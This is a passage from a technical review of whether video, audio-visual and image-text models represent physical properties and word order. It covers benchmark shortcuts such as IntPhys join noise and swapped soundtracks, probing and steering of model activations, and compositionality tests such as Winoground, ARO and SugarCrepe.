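### A flaw in the older IntPhys benchmark

Controlled pairs are useful only if the two clips differ in nothing but the feature being tested. The original IntPhys, a silent video benchmark, shows why this is hard to guarantee. Its clips are simple animated scenes, some of them impossible, such as one in which an object vanishes while behind a screen. A model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip than for the possible one.

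Each impossible clip in IntPhys joins the start of one rendered scene to the end of another. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that each scene had its own faint visual noise, a difference of one or two brightness levels out of 255. The noise changed abruptly at the join, sometimes seconds before the screen fell and revealed the impossible event.

To find out how much this mattered, they wrote a simple detector that finds the frame where the two clips of a pair first differ and picks the clip whose background changes more at that point. The detector uses no information about objects or motion, but it identified the impossible clip in 99.8 per cent of 6,480 pairs. Their corrected version, IntPhys v1.1, replaces nearly matching pixels in each impossible clip with those of its possible partner, so that the noise no longer changes at the join.

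| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 |
| JEP-AV, large | 98.4 | 69.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, largest version | 92.4 | 64.6 |
| V-JEPA 2, second-largest version | 87.3 | 69.4 |

V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 are video-only models that also learn by joint-embedding prediction. All four models remain well above chance, so they picked up something about the physical events. But their apparently near-perfect performance came mostly from the join. A better predictor may be especially vulnerable to such a flaw, because small unexpected changes in a static background stand out more when it predicts everything else well.

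IntPhys-X is less prone to this problem because both of its options are consistent clips, and each is the correct answer to one of the queries. An accidental cue could reveal the answer only if it appeared in both the picture and the sound.

### Shifted, muted and swapped soundtracks

Another shortcut in ordinary videos is to guess the sound from the picture. When a skateboarder crashes on concrete, a model can describe a thud without using the soundtrack. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) test for this in *When Vision Speaks for Sound* by altering the audio and leaving the picture unchanged. They move the sound about two seconds earlier or later, replace it with silence, or substitute the soundtrack of another video. Most of the videos come from a collection of accidents, such as falls and breakages, where the picture strongly suggests a particular sound.

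The table shows the percentage of clips that each model answered correctly. For a shifted clip, the model had to detect the shift and identify its direction.

| Model | Timing, original sound | Timing, shifted sound | Silence noticed | Swapped sound noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 4.2 | 19.9 |
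| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 54.9 | 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 15.3 |

Results on the unaltered clips can mislead. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, labelled every synchronised clip correctly, but only because it labelled almost every clip as synchronised. Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 through an interface that does not pass on the audio from videos. For a clip whose sound was 2.4 seconds late, its answer was that the impact lined up with the fall and that any offset was probably under 0.2 seconds.

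The silence test is the clearest evidence that models infer sound from the picture. The prompt, "Describe the audio you hear in this video", suggests there is something to hear, but a model that used the soundtrack still should not report crashes and music in a silent clip.

The swap results are harder to interpret. The researchers asked models to describe what they saw and heard, without asking whether the two matched. Another language model then marked each description as a failure unless it expressed some doubt about the match. A model that accurately described a skateboard fall and an unrelated voice could therefore fail because it didn't remark on the combination.

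### Training a model to check the soundtrack

Wen and colleagues tried to correct the problem in Qwen3-Omni. They first trained it on example answers about altered clips, then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the better answer in each pair it is shown. In many pairs, the right answer for the original video was the wrong one for the shifted version, so the model could not succeed from the picture alone. This stage used 10,000 pairs, including some with ordinary questions about videos to preserve the model's general abilities. Finally, they added a small number of muted and swapped examples.

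The average score across the three kinds of alteration rose by 28 percentage points. Accuracy on timing rose from 34.3 to 83.1 per cent before the muted and swapped examples were added to the training. The starting figure is close to the 33 per cent that a model would get by always answering "synchronised", because two thirds of the test clips were shifted. Scores on general video tests stayed about the same or rose slightly.

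The gain on timing carried over to a separate collection of videos, where accuracy rose from 36.8 to 56.4 per cent, so the model had learned more than a phrase to repeat. The trained model also detected large shifts more easily than small ones, as expected if it compares the timing of events in the picture and the sound. The original model failed on both.

But the new skill was narrow. Training on shifted soundtracks only slightly improved performance on missing and swapped ones until the researchers added examples of those too. A model that had learned to check the soundtrack in general should also have detected when it was missing. The evidence therefore suggests that training taught the model one or more specific checks rather than broadly improving its understanding.

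Another possibility is that the model registered the sound but didn't use it in its answer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a smaller relative, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Its captions scored 60 per cent for describing the sound when sound and picture belonged together, but only 23 per cent when the soundtracks were swapped. Yet when the researchers converted the model's internal activations for the swapped sound into words, those words scored 61.4 per cent. The 23 and 61.4 per cent scores are not strictly comparable, because a list of decoded words can score well more easily than a caption can. But blocking visual information in the later layers also improved the model's descriptions of the sound, which supports the idea that the picture was overriding it.

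Models can use sound even when it conflicts with the picture. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, traced how much video and audio contributed to each word in captions from nine models. Video contributed more overall, but when the picture and sound came from different events, words for the heard event drew more on audio than on video in most models. The method assigns contributions according to where in the network the information was read, and the information there may already be a mixture of audio and video.

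If a model already represented the sound, a few thousand examples could teach it to report the sound without teaching it anything new about sound. That would be useful, but it would be little evidence that the model understands physics. To notice a late thud, a model only has to compare when the impact appears with when the sound occurs, and noticing silence requires no physical knowledge. None of the three alterations changes a physical property while keeping the object the same, as adding water to a glass would.

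Testing the trained model on IntPhys-X could show how far its training generalizes. The original Qwen3-Omni scored between 49 and 56 per cent on eight of the nine tests without context, and 61.1 per cent on real material clips. If the trained version improved only on count and timing, it would have applied its timing check to new videos. An improvement on size, which the training did not target, would be much better evidence that it had learned to relate sounds to the physical properties of objects in the videos.

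## Reading and altering physical variables inside the models

A model that picks or produces the wrong sound may still represent the right physical property. A probe can find that property in the activations, but researchers then have to check that the probe isn't only detecting the object's category.

### Damping in sounds and pictures

Afolabi, Selyutin and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Physics Can Vision Learn from Audio?*, chose damping, which makes a struck object fall silent. Cloth is far more damped than glass, but damping also varies within a material, for example between a thin metal sheet and a solid metal block. They measured it in Owens and colleagues' drumstick recordings by fitting a decaying curve to the amplitude A of each impact:

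A(t) = A₀ e^(−βt) + C

Here β is the damping rate and C is background noise. They combined β with the sound's strongest frequency, f, to get the quality factor:

Q = πf / β

The amplitude falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in 1/β seconds. In that time the object completes f/β oscillations, which equals Q/π. The median Q was 412 for glass and 15 for cloth, or about 131 and 5 oscillations. Because Q also depends on frequency, an object with a higher Q can ring for a shorter time. A glass that rings at 2,000 Hz with a β of 20 per second has a Q of 314, while a metal bowl that rings at 500 Hz with a β of 14 per second has a Q of 112 but rings for longer.

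The probe was a linear regression that predicted the logarithm of Q from a frozen model's activations. Afolabi and colleagues scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe ranks the impacts by Q perfectly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. They probed PE-AV, the contrastive model of sound and video from the matching tests, and two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Each visual model received one frame from the moment of impact.

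| What the probe reads | All materials together | Unseen materials | Metal only | Wood only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-AV, sound | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| PE-AV, picture | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| CLIP, picture | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| DINOv2, picture | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The score of 0.73 for sound shows that the model retains information about Q, not that it infers something hidden, because Q was calculated from the same recordings the model was given. The picture scores are the better test of inference.

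When all the materials are pooled, category recall could explain those scores. Assigning each impact the median Q of its true material produces a correlation of 0.43, higher than any visual model achieved. When Afolabi and colleagues instead guessed the material from CLIP's activations, with 46 per cent accuracy, the same method gave 0.28, matching the CLIP probe.

To keep the probe from relying on material categories, they trained it on 16 materials and tested it on impacts of the seventeenth. A prediction based only on the material would give the same Q for all of these impacts and score zero. The probe still scored 0.60 using sound. Using pictures, PE-AV's score fell from 0.36 to 0.20, no better than CLIP's, even though PE-AV had trained on sound as well as pictures. PE-AV's visual side seems to have learned mostly about object categories from this extra training. However, PE-AV normally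 processes video, so testing it on a single frame may understate what it learned.

Q also mixes pitch with damping, and in these recordings it follows pitch closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A probe could therefore predict Q well from pitch alone. Separate probes for the two quantities show that PE-AV's sound activations contain information about damping itself. On unseen materials, the correlation was 0.69 for β and 0.49 for pitch.

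### Teaching an image model with sound

Afolabi and colleagues then tried to transfer this information from sound to vision. They added a small trainable network to the frozen CLIP model and trained it contrastively to match pictures of each impact with PE-AV's code for the sound. Its input was four frames, from 0.1 seconds before the impact to 0.2 seconds after. They used no values of Q in the training.

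With all the materials together, the correlation rose to 0.44, about the same as when the true material is known. On materials withheld from both the probe and the new network, it was 0.234 for one frame, 0.285 for four frames without sound training, and 0.338 for four frames with it. About half of the improvement came from the extra frames, which show the object moving, and the rest came from sound training, which helped on 14 of the 17 materials.

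A shuffled-teacher control tests whether each picture must be paired with its own sound. The researchers retrained the network using the sound of a random impact for each picture. The correlation across all materials was 0.298 without sound training, 0.359 with shuffled sounds and 0.466 with the right sounds, in the best of three runs. About a third of the gain therefore did not depend on correct pairing. The rest did, but correct pairs may have helped only by teaching the network to recognise materials. The held-out-material test rules out that explanation, but Afolabi and colleagues report the shuffled control only for all materials together. Running it on the held-out materials would show how much of the 0.053 gain from sound depends on correct pairing.

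Five of the seventeen materials (gravel, grass, dirt, leaves and rock) also account for about three quarters of the total gain over a single frame, and the other twelve gain only about 0.03 each on average. Loose materials don't ring at one clear pitch, and the decay curve fitted only 33 per cent of the gravel impacts well enough to use, compared with 91 per cent for glass. In gravel, Q may partly reflect how many stones the stick disturbed, which a camera can see. The evidence that the model learned about the damping of solid objects from sound is therefore weak.

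### When a model has to predict touch

A simulated experiment separates what a model receives from what it has to predict. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k. Away from the walls, an object's velocity v follows

m × dv/dt = k d^(3/2) − γ m v

where d is how far the finger presses into the object. When the finger lets go, the first term disappears and the mass cancels, so only drag determines how quickly the object slows down. Stiffness mainly affects the height and length of the force peak on contact, and hardly changes the object's path.

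Tan and colleagues trained small joint-embedding models on this world. Every model received visual input from the scene and predicted a learned summary of future moments. Some also received touch and body sensing (the finger's position and velocity), and some were trained to predict those signals. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each property during contact. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

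| Received | Predicted besides the summary | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Vision, touch, body | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Body | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Vision, touch, body | Touch, body | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness could be read from inside a model that had to predict touch without ever receiving it, but not from one that received the full touch signal and did not have to predict it. This is because training rewards a model for representing a property only if that property changes the expected value of something the model must predict. Stiffness strongly changes the peak force but barely changes how the scene looks later.

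This is the clearest evidence so far in favour of cross-modal prediction, because adding a second signal made it useful for the model to represent a hidden cause. By the same reasoning, predicting sound should help models represent properties that affect an object's sound but not its visible motion, such as the wall thickness of a glass. But a network that Tan and colleagues trained directly to estimate stiffness from all the signals reached 0.78, so even the best predictive model exposed only part of the available information about stiffness.

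How far ahead a model predicts matters too. In one set of vision-only models, the R² for the object's velocity rose from 0.30 to 0.64 when the model had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead as well as one. A small difference in speed barely changes the object's position in the next frame but changes it noticeably over 16 frames.

Recordings from real robots partly confirm the result. On new tasks, force could not be read from inside a model that received force readings but did not predict them (R² of −0.16), while a model that both received and predicted them reached 0.88. An untrained network with the same inputs reached 0.91, so training without force as a target had removed information that was there at the start. But predicting force from images alone did not work on the real data (R² of −0.21), so the most striking part of the simulated result, learning about touch without receiving it, was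 not reproduced.

### Readable properties that forecasts ignore

Tan and colleagues also checked whether each model's forecasts depended on the hidden properties. They varied one property in the simulator and divided the change in the forecast by the change in the true outcome. A ratio of 1 means the forecast changed as much as the true outcome, and 0 means it didn't change at all.

Drag was barely readable during contact in the model that received and predicted every signal. But when an object glided freely, the distance that model predicted fell as drag increased, at almost exactly the right rate (a ratio of 1.04). Another version was trained with extra targets that made the hidden properties easier to read. A probe could read drag from this version almost perfectly during glides, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would travel further.

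For mass, the extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48. The ratio for the predicted effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error in that prediction did not fall. The frozen activations did contain the information needed for much better predictions. When the researchers trained a new output network on them to predict the difference that a push makes, the error was nearly half what it was when they trained it to predict the learned summary (0.19 against 0.34). The models had only about five million parameters and dealt with a flat, simple world, but the experiment still shows that a successful probe cannot establish whether a model uses a property.

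### Surprise tests and video generators

The same gap between reading and using complicates a well-known claim for joint-embedding prediction. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, an early joint-embedding video model from Meta, with surprise tests like the original IntPhys. The method comes from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. V-JEPA's prediction error was larger for the impossible video than for the possible one in 98 per cent of pairs from IntPhys, 66 per cent from a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62 per cent from a third, InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did little better than an untrained network, as did two models that answered in words, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

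The 98 per cent score should now be discounted, because Garrido and colleagues used the original IntPhys, in which noise at the joins gave away the impossible clips. Villar-Corrales and colleagues have since corrected this. On the corrected version, later V-JEPA models did only about as well as V-JEPA did on the other two benchmarks. Some of the difference between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 on IntPhys may also come from how sensitive each model is to the noise.

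V-JEPA's successes were also uneven. A smaller version scored 98 per cent on GRASP's tests of whether objects need support, but Garrido and colleagues found no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. They also chose the video length that gave each model its best score on each property, so all the scores are best cases. They did not conclude that pixel prediction can never work.

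Evidence suggests that models trained to generate pixels do contain such information. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined three video diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise in steps. To see how a model would represent an existing video, they ran its generation process backwards from the video to noise and recorded the activations along the way. A linear probe then used these activations to classify the video as physically possible or impossible. Average probe accuracy across IntPhys and InfLevel was 81 per cent for the best diffusion model, a small version of Wan, and 71 per cent for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input performed at chance.

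The title suggests that these models know physics that their videos don't show. But the probe was applied to the models' responses to benchmark videos, while the evidence that such models generate impossible events comes mainly from other tests, such as Physics-IQ. Detecting that an object has vanished is easier than generating a correct collision. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of possible and impossible videos, which V-JEPA did not need in the surprise test. Since the study used the original IntPhys, the faulty joins may have helped here too.

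The comparison between types of model depends heavily on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) applied the same probes to several types. A linear probe read the average of the activations over the whole video, while an attentive probe, a small network, could compare different moments. They tested the probes on IntPhys2, a newer benchmark, and MVP, a set of closely matched pairs drawn mostly from InfLevel and GRASP. The table shows the percentage of scenes or pairs that each probe classified entirely correctly. Random answers would score about 17 per cent on IntPhys2 and 25 per cent on MVP.

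| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

With a linear probe, the kind Esmati and colleagues used, the diffusion model LTX-Video comes first on MVP and a close second on IntPhys2. It comes last on both benchmarks with the attentive probe, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The IntPhys2 test contained only 51 scenes, so small differences there mean little.

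VideoMAE's results also help explain why it fails the surprise test. A trained probe can detect information about impossible events in its activations, but its prediction error hardly rises during these events. This is probably because errors in texture and lighting are much larger than the error from a missing ball. Predicting a learned summary of the video avoids some of these errors, so the surprise test may measure both whether a model contains physical information and how clearly its prediction error reflects that information.

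### Speed and gravity inside video generators

A model can classify a video as impossible without representing the value of any physical quantity. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) looked for such values in Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. The researchers simulated videos of balls rolling, colliding or flying through the air, added noise and gave them to the models. They then applied linear probes to the activations for the small part of each frame around the ball.

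Probes predicted a rolling ball's speed with an R² between 0.91 and 0.98. For the strength of gravity, which varied between videos, the R² was 0.92 in Wan, 0.90 in CogVideoX and 0.61 in Open-Sora. The gravity result is more interesting because a single frame can't show acceleration, and the same kind of probe on the models' input reached only 0.2 to 0.3. The networks had combined information from several moments, and the probe could read the result at the ball's position.

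The result for mass means much less. All the balls had the same density, so a probe could predict a ball's mass from its size. Kneifl and colleagues fixed the density on purpose, because a video of a rolling ball cannot otherwise reveal its mass. But their probes, unlike Tan and colleagues', therefore did not test whether a generator can infer a hidden weight from motion.

To test whether the probes relied on the scene's appearance, Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, the camera angle or the number of balls, or replaced the ball with a can. Nearly half of the probes then did worse than guessing the average. Most still ranked the videos in roughly the right order, but their predictions were off mainly in scale. After the researchers corrected the scale using ten videos from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and 0.30 for Open-Sora. Open-Sora had scored 0.84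 in the original scenes, so success in familiar scenes did not guarantee success in new ones.

### How motion is arranged across layers

A physics simulator stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every later calculation. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026) examined whether V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 do something similar. They probed each layer with videos of a single moving ball. The ball's speed and the size of its acceleration could be read from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion could be read only from about a third of the way through the network. The models' ability to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos appeared at the same depth, then weakened towards the output.

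Information about direction and the distinction between possible and impossible videos can appear together in a model without one depending on the other. Joseph and colleagues found almost no overlap between the activation patterns that carried each. They concluded that the models build a separate representation for each task, rather than keeping compact physical variables for reuse as a physics engine would.

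The comparison does not quite support that conclusion. The impossible IntPhys videos show objects that vanish, change shape or jump, and even a perfect physics engine would not need a ball's direction to detect that a cube had become a cone. Two unrelated patterns are also nearly certain to overlap little in a network with a thousand or more activations per layer. A fairer comparison would use a task that requires direction, such as predicting which of two targets a ball will hit.

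The researchers also disabled attention between nearby patches and moments of the video in the layers where direction becomes readable. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Accuracy at naming objects in photographs stayed at about 33 per cent, so these layers do something specific to motion. But when the researchers blocked attention mainly between nearby moments, IntPhys accuracy fell to 52 per cent, close to chance, while the R² for direction was still 0.83. Encoding direction and doing well on IntPhys therefore seem to need partly different computations.

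### Changing a variable and checking the output

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ran an early test of whether a generator uses the information a probe can read from it, using Stable Diffusion, which generates still images from text. A linear probe could tell which parts of the finished image would belong to the main object, often while the image was still too noisy for a person to see anything. The overlap between the area the probe marked and the object in the finished image was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for a probe on an untrained network. Another probe could estimate how far away each part of the scene was.

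They then altered the activations in the first five of fifteen steps until the probe's outline had moved by roughly 100 pixels in each direction, and let the model finish the picture with the same text and starting noise. A separate program found the main object in the new image. Its overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the unaltered image. Shifting the depth map also moved the depth of the finished scene, with an error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the change.

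This is good evidence that the model uses a layout of the scene to draw it, because the researchers measured the effect in the picture rather than in the activations they had changed. It doesn't show that the model represents forces or motion, since a photograph's layout contains neither.

An experiment that measures its effect with the same probe is much weaker. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear probe to recognise impossible videos from layer 5 of VideoMAE. The probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b. Alam added a multiple, α, of those same weights, scaled to length 1, to the activations. The probe's score then becomes

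w · (h + α w / |w|) + b = (w · h + b) + α |w|

The probe's score must rise by α|w|, however the network uses its activations, so a large enough α made the probe classify every video as impossible. The probe reads layer 5, so changes to later layers cannot affect its score. Alam found that these changes had no effect, but took this as a sign that the model's physical knowledge is in the earlier layers. The experiment does not show whether VideoMAE uses the information that the probe reads.

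Joseph and colleagues' attempt to change a ball's direction has a milder version of this problem. When they changed the activations along one probe's direction, the average error from the target angle was still more than 80 degrees. Changing them along dozens of directions at once brought the error below half a degree. This shows that the network spreads the ball's direction over many activations, and that someone who tested only one probe could wrongly conclude that it can't be controlled. But they measured success by decoding the angle from the activations, so the result doesn't show whether later parts of the network would use the new angle.

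Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time while a model generated a video, then used their probes to measure how impossible the finished video looked. In Wan, noise in the early layers, especially layers 3 to 5, had the largest effect, although physical plausibility was easiest to read at around layer 22. So the layer where a probe works best may not be the best place to intervene. But random noise can spoil a whole video, and a probe may mark a badly damaged video as impossible for reasons unrelated to physics. The test therefore locates layers that are sensitive to noise but doesn't show that they carry a physical variable.

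A readable signal can be useful even if the generator makes little use of it. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) applies a small network to the activations of a half-finished generation to score how plausible the video will be. Using these scores to pick the better candidates early, or to guide the generator, makes the finished videos more plausible without retraining the generator. When the scores are used only to pick candidates, the generator works as before and the improvement comes from the selection.

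Kneifl and colleagues ran the most direct test of a motion variable by trying to reverse a rolling ball. They took starting noise from which a model generated a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations towards the probe's pattern for "right" during the early, noisiest steps. In all three models, some of the balls then rolled right in the finished video. Pushing towards "left" never produced a rightward roll, so disturbance alone did not cause the reversals. Asking for a rightward roll in the prompt worked less often, reversing 30 per cent of the balls in Wan, 4 per cent in Open-Sora and under 2 per cent in CogVideoX.

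The result shows that the generators use information about direction, but that information may be quite concrete. The researchers applied a separate change at every position in the video, so they may have roughly specified where the ball should appear at each moment. A model could follow those specifications without a general variable for velocity.

Kneifl and colleagues could not steer the other quantities. Applying the same change everywhere in the video did not work, and they had too few videos to train reliable position-by-position probes. Gravity would be the most informative of these quantities to change. If researchers raised it inside the model and left the launch speed alone, the ball should not rise as high and should come down sooner, along a path they could calculate in advance.

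## Shortcuts in models that link images and text

A model that matches pictures with captions can often do so without determining how an event unfolds, which a model that generates video has to do, because the objects in a scene usually indicate what is happening. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words but describe different events. A model that has learned only which things appear together will score both captions equally for a photograph of a horse in a field.

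Such a model would still do well on ordinary data. Photographs of horses and grass hardly ever show the second event. And when the model has to pick the right caption from a large collection, the others are mostly about kitchens and buses, so "horse" and "grass" are enough in any order. Researchers call this behaviour a bag of words, because the model treats a sentence as an unordered collection. The simplest version adds up one list of numbers per word:

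black + jacket + blue + sky = blue + jacket + black + sky

If a text network ignores word order, "a black jacket under a blue sky" has the same code as "a blue jacket under a black sky", and no later step can tell them apart. Real text networks read words in order, so they could keep the difference, but whether they do depends on what their training rewards.

### Two pictures and two captions

By 2017, researchers who built datasets of questions about photographs were already trying to stop models from answering from the question alone. For example, "green" is usually the right answer when someone asks what colour the grass is, even without the photograph.

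*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that a model cannot pass if it ignores the images. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores all four pairings of image and caption. It passes the text test if each image scores higher with its own caption, and the image test if each caption scores higher with its own image. The group score is the share of examples on which it passes both. A model that ignores the images prefers the same caption for both, so it fails every text test.

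| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL, the best model on the group score | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

It is odd that the models do worse than random scores. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, explain most of it. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
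|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image B | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other. But image B scores higher than image A with both captions, perhaps because it shows the shared objects more clearly, so caption A is matched to the wrong image and the example fails. To remove this effect, Anudeep and Poddar average the codes of the two captions and subtract from each image's code the part that lies along that average. They prove that this never changes which caption scores higher for an image, and that the group score then equals the original text score. For CLIP, the group score rose from 9 per cent in their run to 31 per cent.

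The chance level also rises, because passing the text test is now enough to pass the whole example, which happens 25 per cent of the time with random scores. On the 233 examples that rearrange words for relations, such as verbs and prepositions, CLIP reached 22.7 per cent, which is no better than chance. It did best, with 80.8 per cent, on 26 examples like "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the words change meaning and the two pictures show different things. So CLIP did well mainly where recognising objects was enough.

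Winoground also tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5 per cent of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent contain unusual text. Winoground has only 400 examples in total, so it can't show much about any single relation.

### Does word order matter to the model?

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test, called ARO (for attribution, relation and order). In each case, the model must choose between a correct caption for an image and a rearranged one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. About 24,000 cases swap the two things in a relation, and about 29,000 swap their attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP scored 62 per cent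 on attributes and not much above chance on relations. Another model, BLIP, scored 88 per cent on attributes, yet gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81 per cent.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why ordinary tests had not exposed this. They shuffled the words in every caption in COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and had the models search for the right caption for each image. Shuffling reduced the share of images for which BLIP ranked a correct caption first from 81.4 to 69.0 per cent, and CLIP's share from 50.3 to 34.1 per cent. The paper calls such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its right answers, though some of that loss may only reflect how unusual shuffled text is. Still, both models kept most of their accuracy without word order.

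To fix this, they added rearranged captions to the training as wrong answers, along with images that closely resemble the right one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised the average score on relations from 63 to 81 per cent. The scores for individual relations make it seem much less likely that this gain came from better recognition of what the images show.

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
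| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 29 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 86 |
| wearing | 949 | 47 | 99 |

Left and right make up nearly two thirds of the cases but barely affect an average that counts every relation equally. They are also the fairest test, because "the cup is to the left of the plate" is as plausible as the reverse, and NegCLIP still performs at chance on them. "Wearing" is a weaker test, because a model can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without using the image. The scores for "in front of" and "behind" moved in opposite directions, which would be surprising if the model had learned to judge depth. A bias towards captions that mention people and animals first would produce this pattern, because it would favour the true caption "the man is in front of the house" but also the false caption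 "the man is behind the house".

### Tests that a blind model can pass

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two programs that never see an image: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO, picking the caption with the higher score from one of these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models. The wrong captions were easy to spot because simple rules had produced phrases like "olives and grapes inside a plate".

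CLIP's failures on ARO are still evidence against contrastive models, since it missed an answer that was available from the text alone as well as from the picture. But models can score well without seeing the picture, so a high score doesn't show that a model has understood the scene.

To repair the test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, and checked by hand that they were wrong. To balance the set, they computed how far each blind program scored the right caption above or below the wrong one for each item. They then discarded items until every gap in favour of the right caption had a matching gap in favour of the wrong one. The two programs therefore score about 50 per cent. The final benchmark has 7,512 items.

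Much of the earlier progress disappeared on SugarCrepe. On old-style swapped captions, a CLIP model trained on similar swaps scored 94.5 per cent, while one given ordinary extra training scored 68.8 per cent. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the same two models scored 76.2 and 70.8 per cent, and people scored 99.5. As usual, the 17 original CLIP models were better at identifying objects than their arrangement. The best of them scored 97 per cent when the wrong caption named a different object, but only 67 per cent when two objects had changed places.

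### What the training objective rewards

Contrastive training rewards a model very little for learning word order. A model that recognises everything in a picture but ignores word order does no worse unless another caption in the same training batch contains the same words rearranged. It then has to split its probability equally between the two captions, which adds one bit to its loss on that example. If one caption in 10,000 has such a rearranged version in its batch, learning word order would reduce the average loss by 0.0001 bits. A network can reduce its loss far more by learning to tell dog breeds apart.

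A captioning model writes a sentence word by word. If it identifies the two animals in a picture of a dog chasing a cat but not their roles, it must guess which to name first. This adds one bit to its prediction loss on every caption of this kind.

A model can resolve some of the uncertainty about word order from language alone. If 95 per cent of sentences about horses, grass and eating put the horse first, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain for it to resolve from the picture. Training gives the model the strongest incentive to use the picture when both orders are plausible.

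Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, compared captioning and contrastive models trained on the same billion web images with text, using about the same amount of computation. They also trained a captioner that never received an image, which is just a language model for web captions, and its scores on ARO are the important ones.

| Model | Attributes | Relations | Order, Flickr30k | Order, COCO |
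|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 53.2 | 39.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| NegCLIP | 71.0 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| Captioner | 88.9 | 86.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Captioner without images | 83.7 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

On relations, the captioner scores 46.9 points higher than the contrastive model, and the blind version, which doesn't receive the picture, scores 46.5 points higher. Access to the picture helps noticeably only on attributes, where it adds about five points.

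The reason lies in how a captioner scores a sentence:

log P(caption | image) = log P(caption) + log [ P(caption, image) / (P(caption) × P(image)) ]

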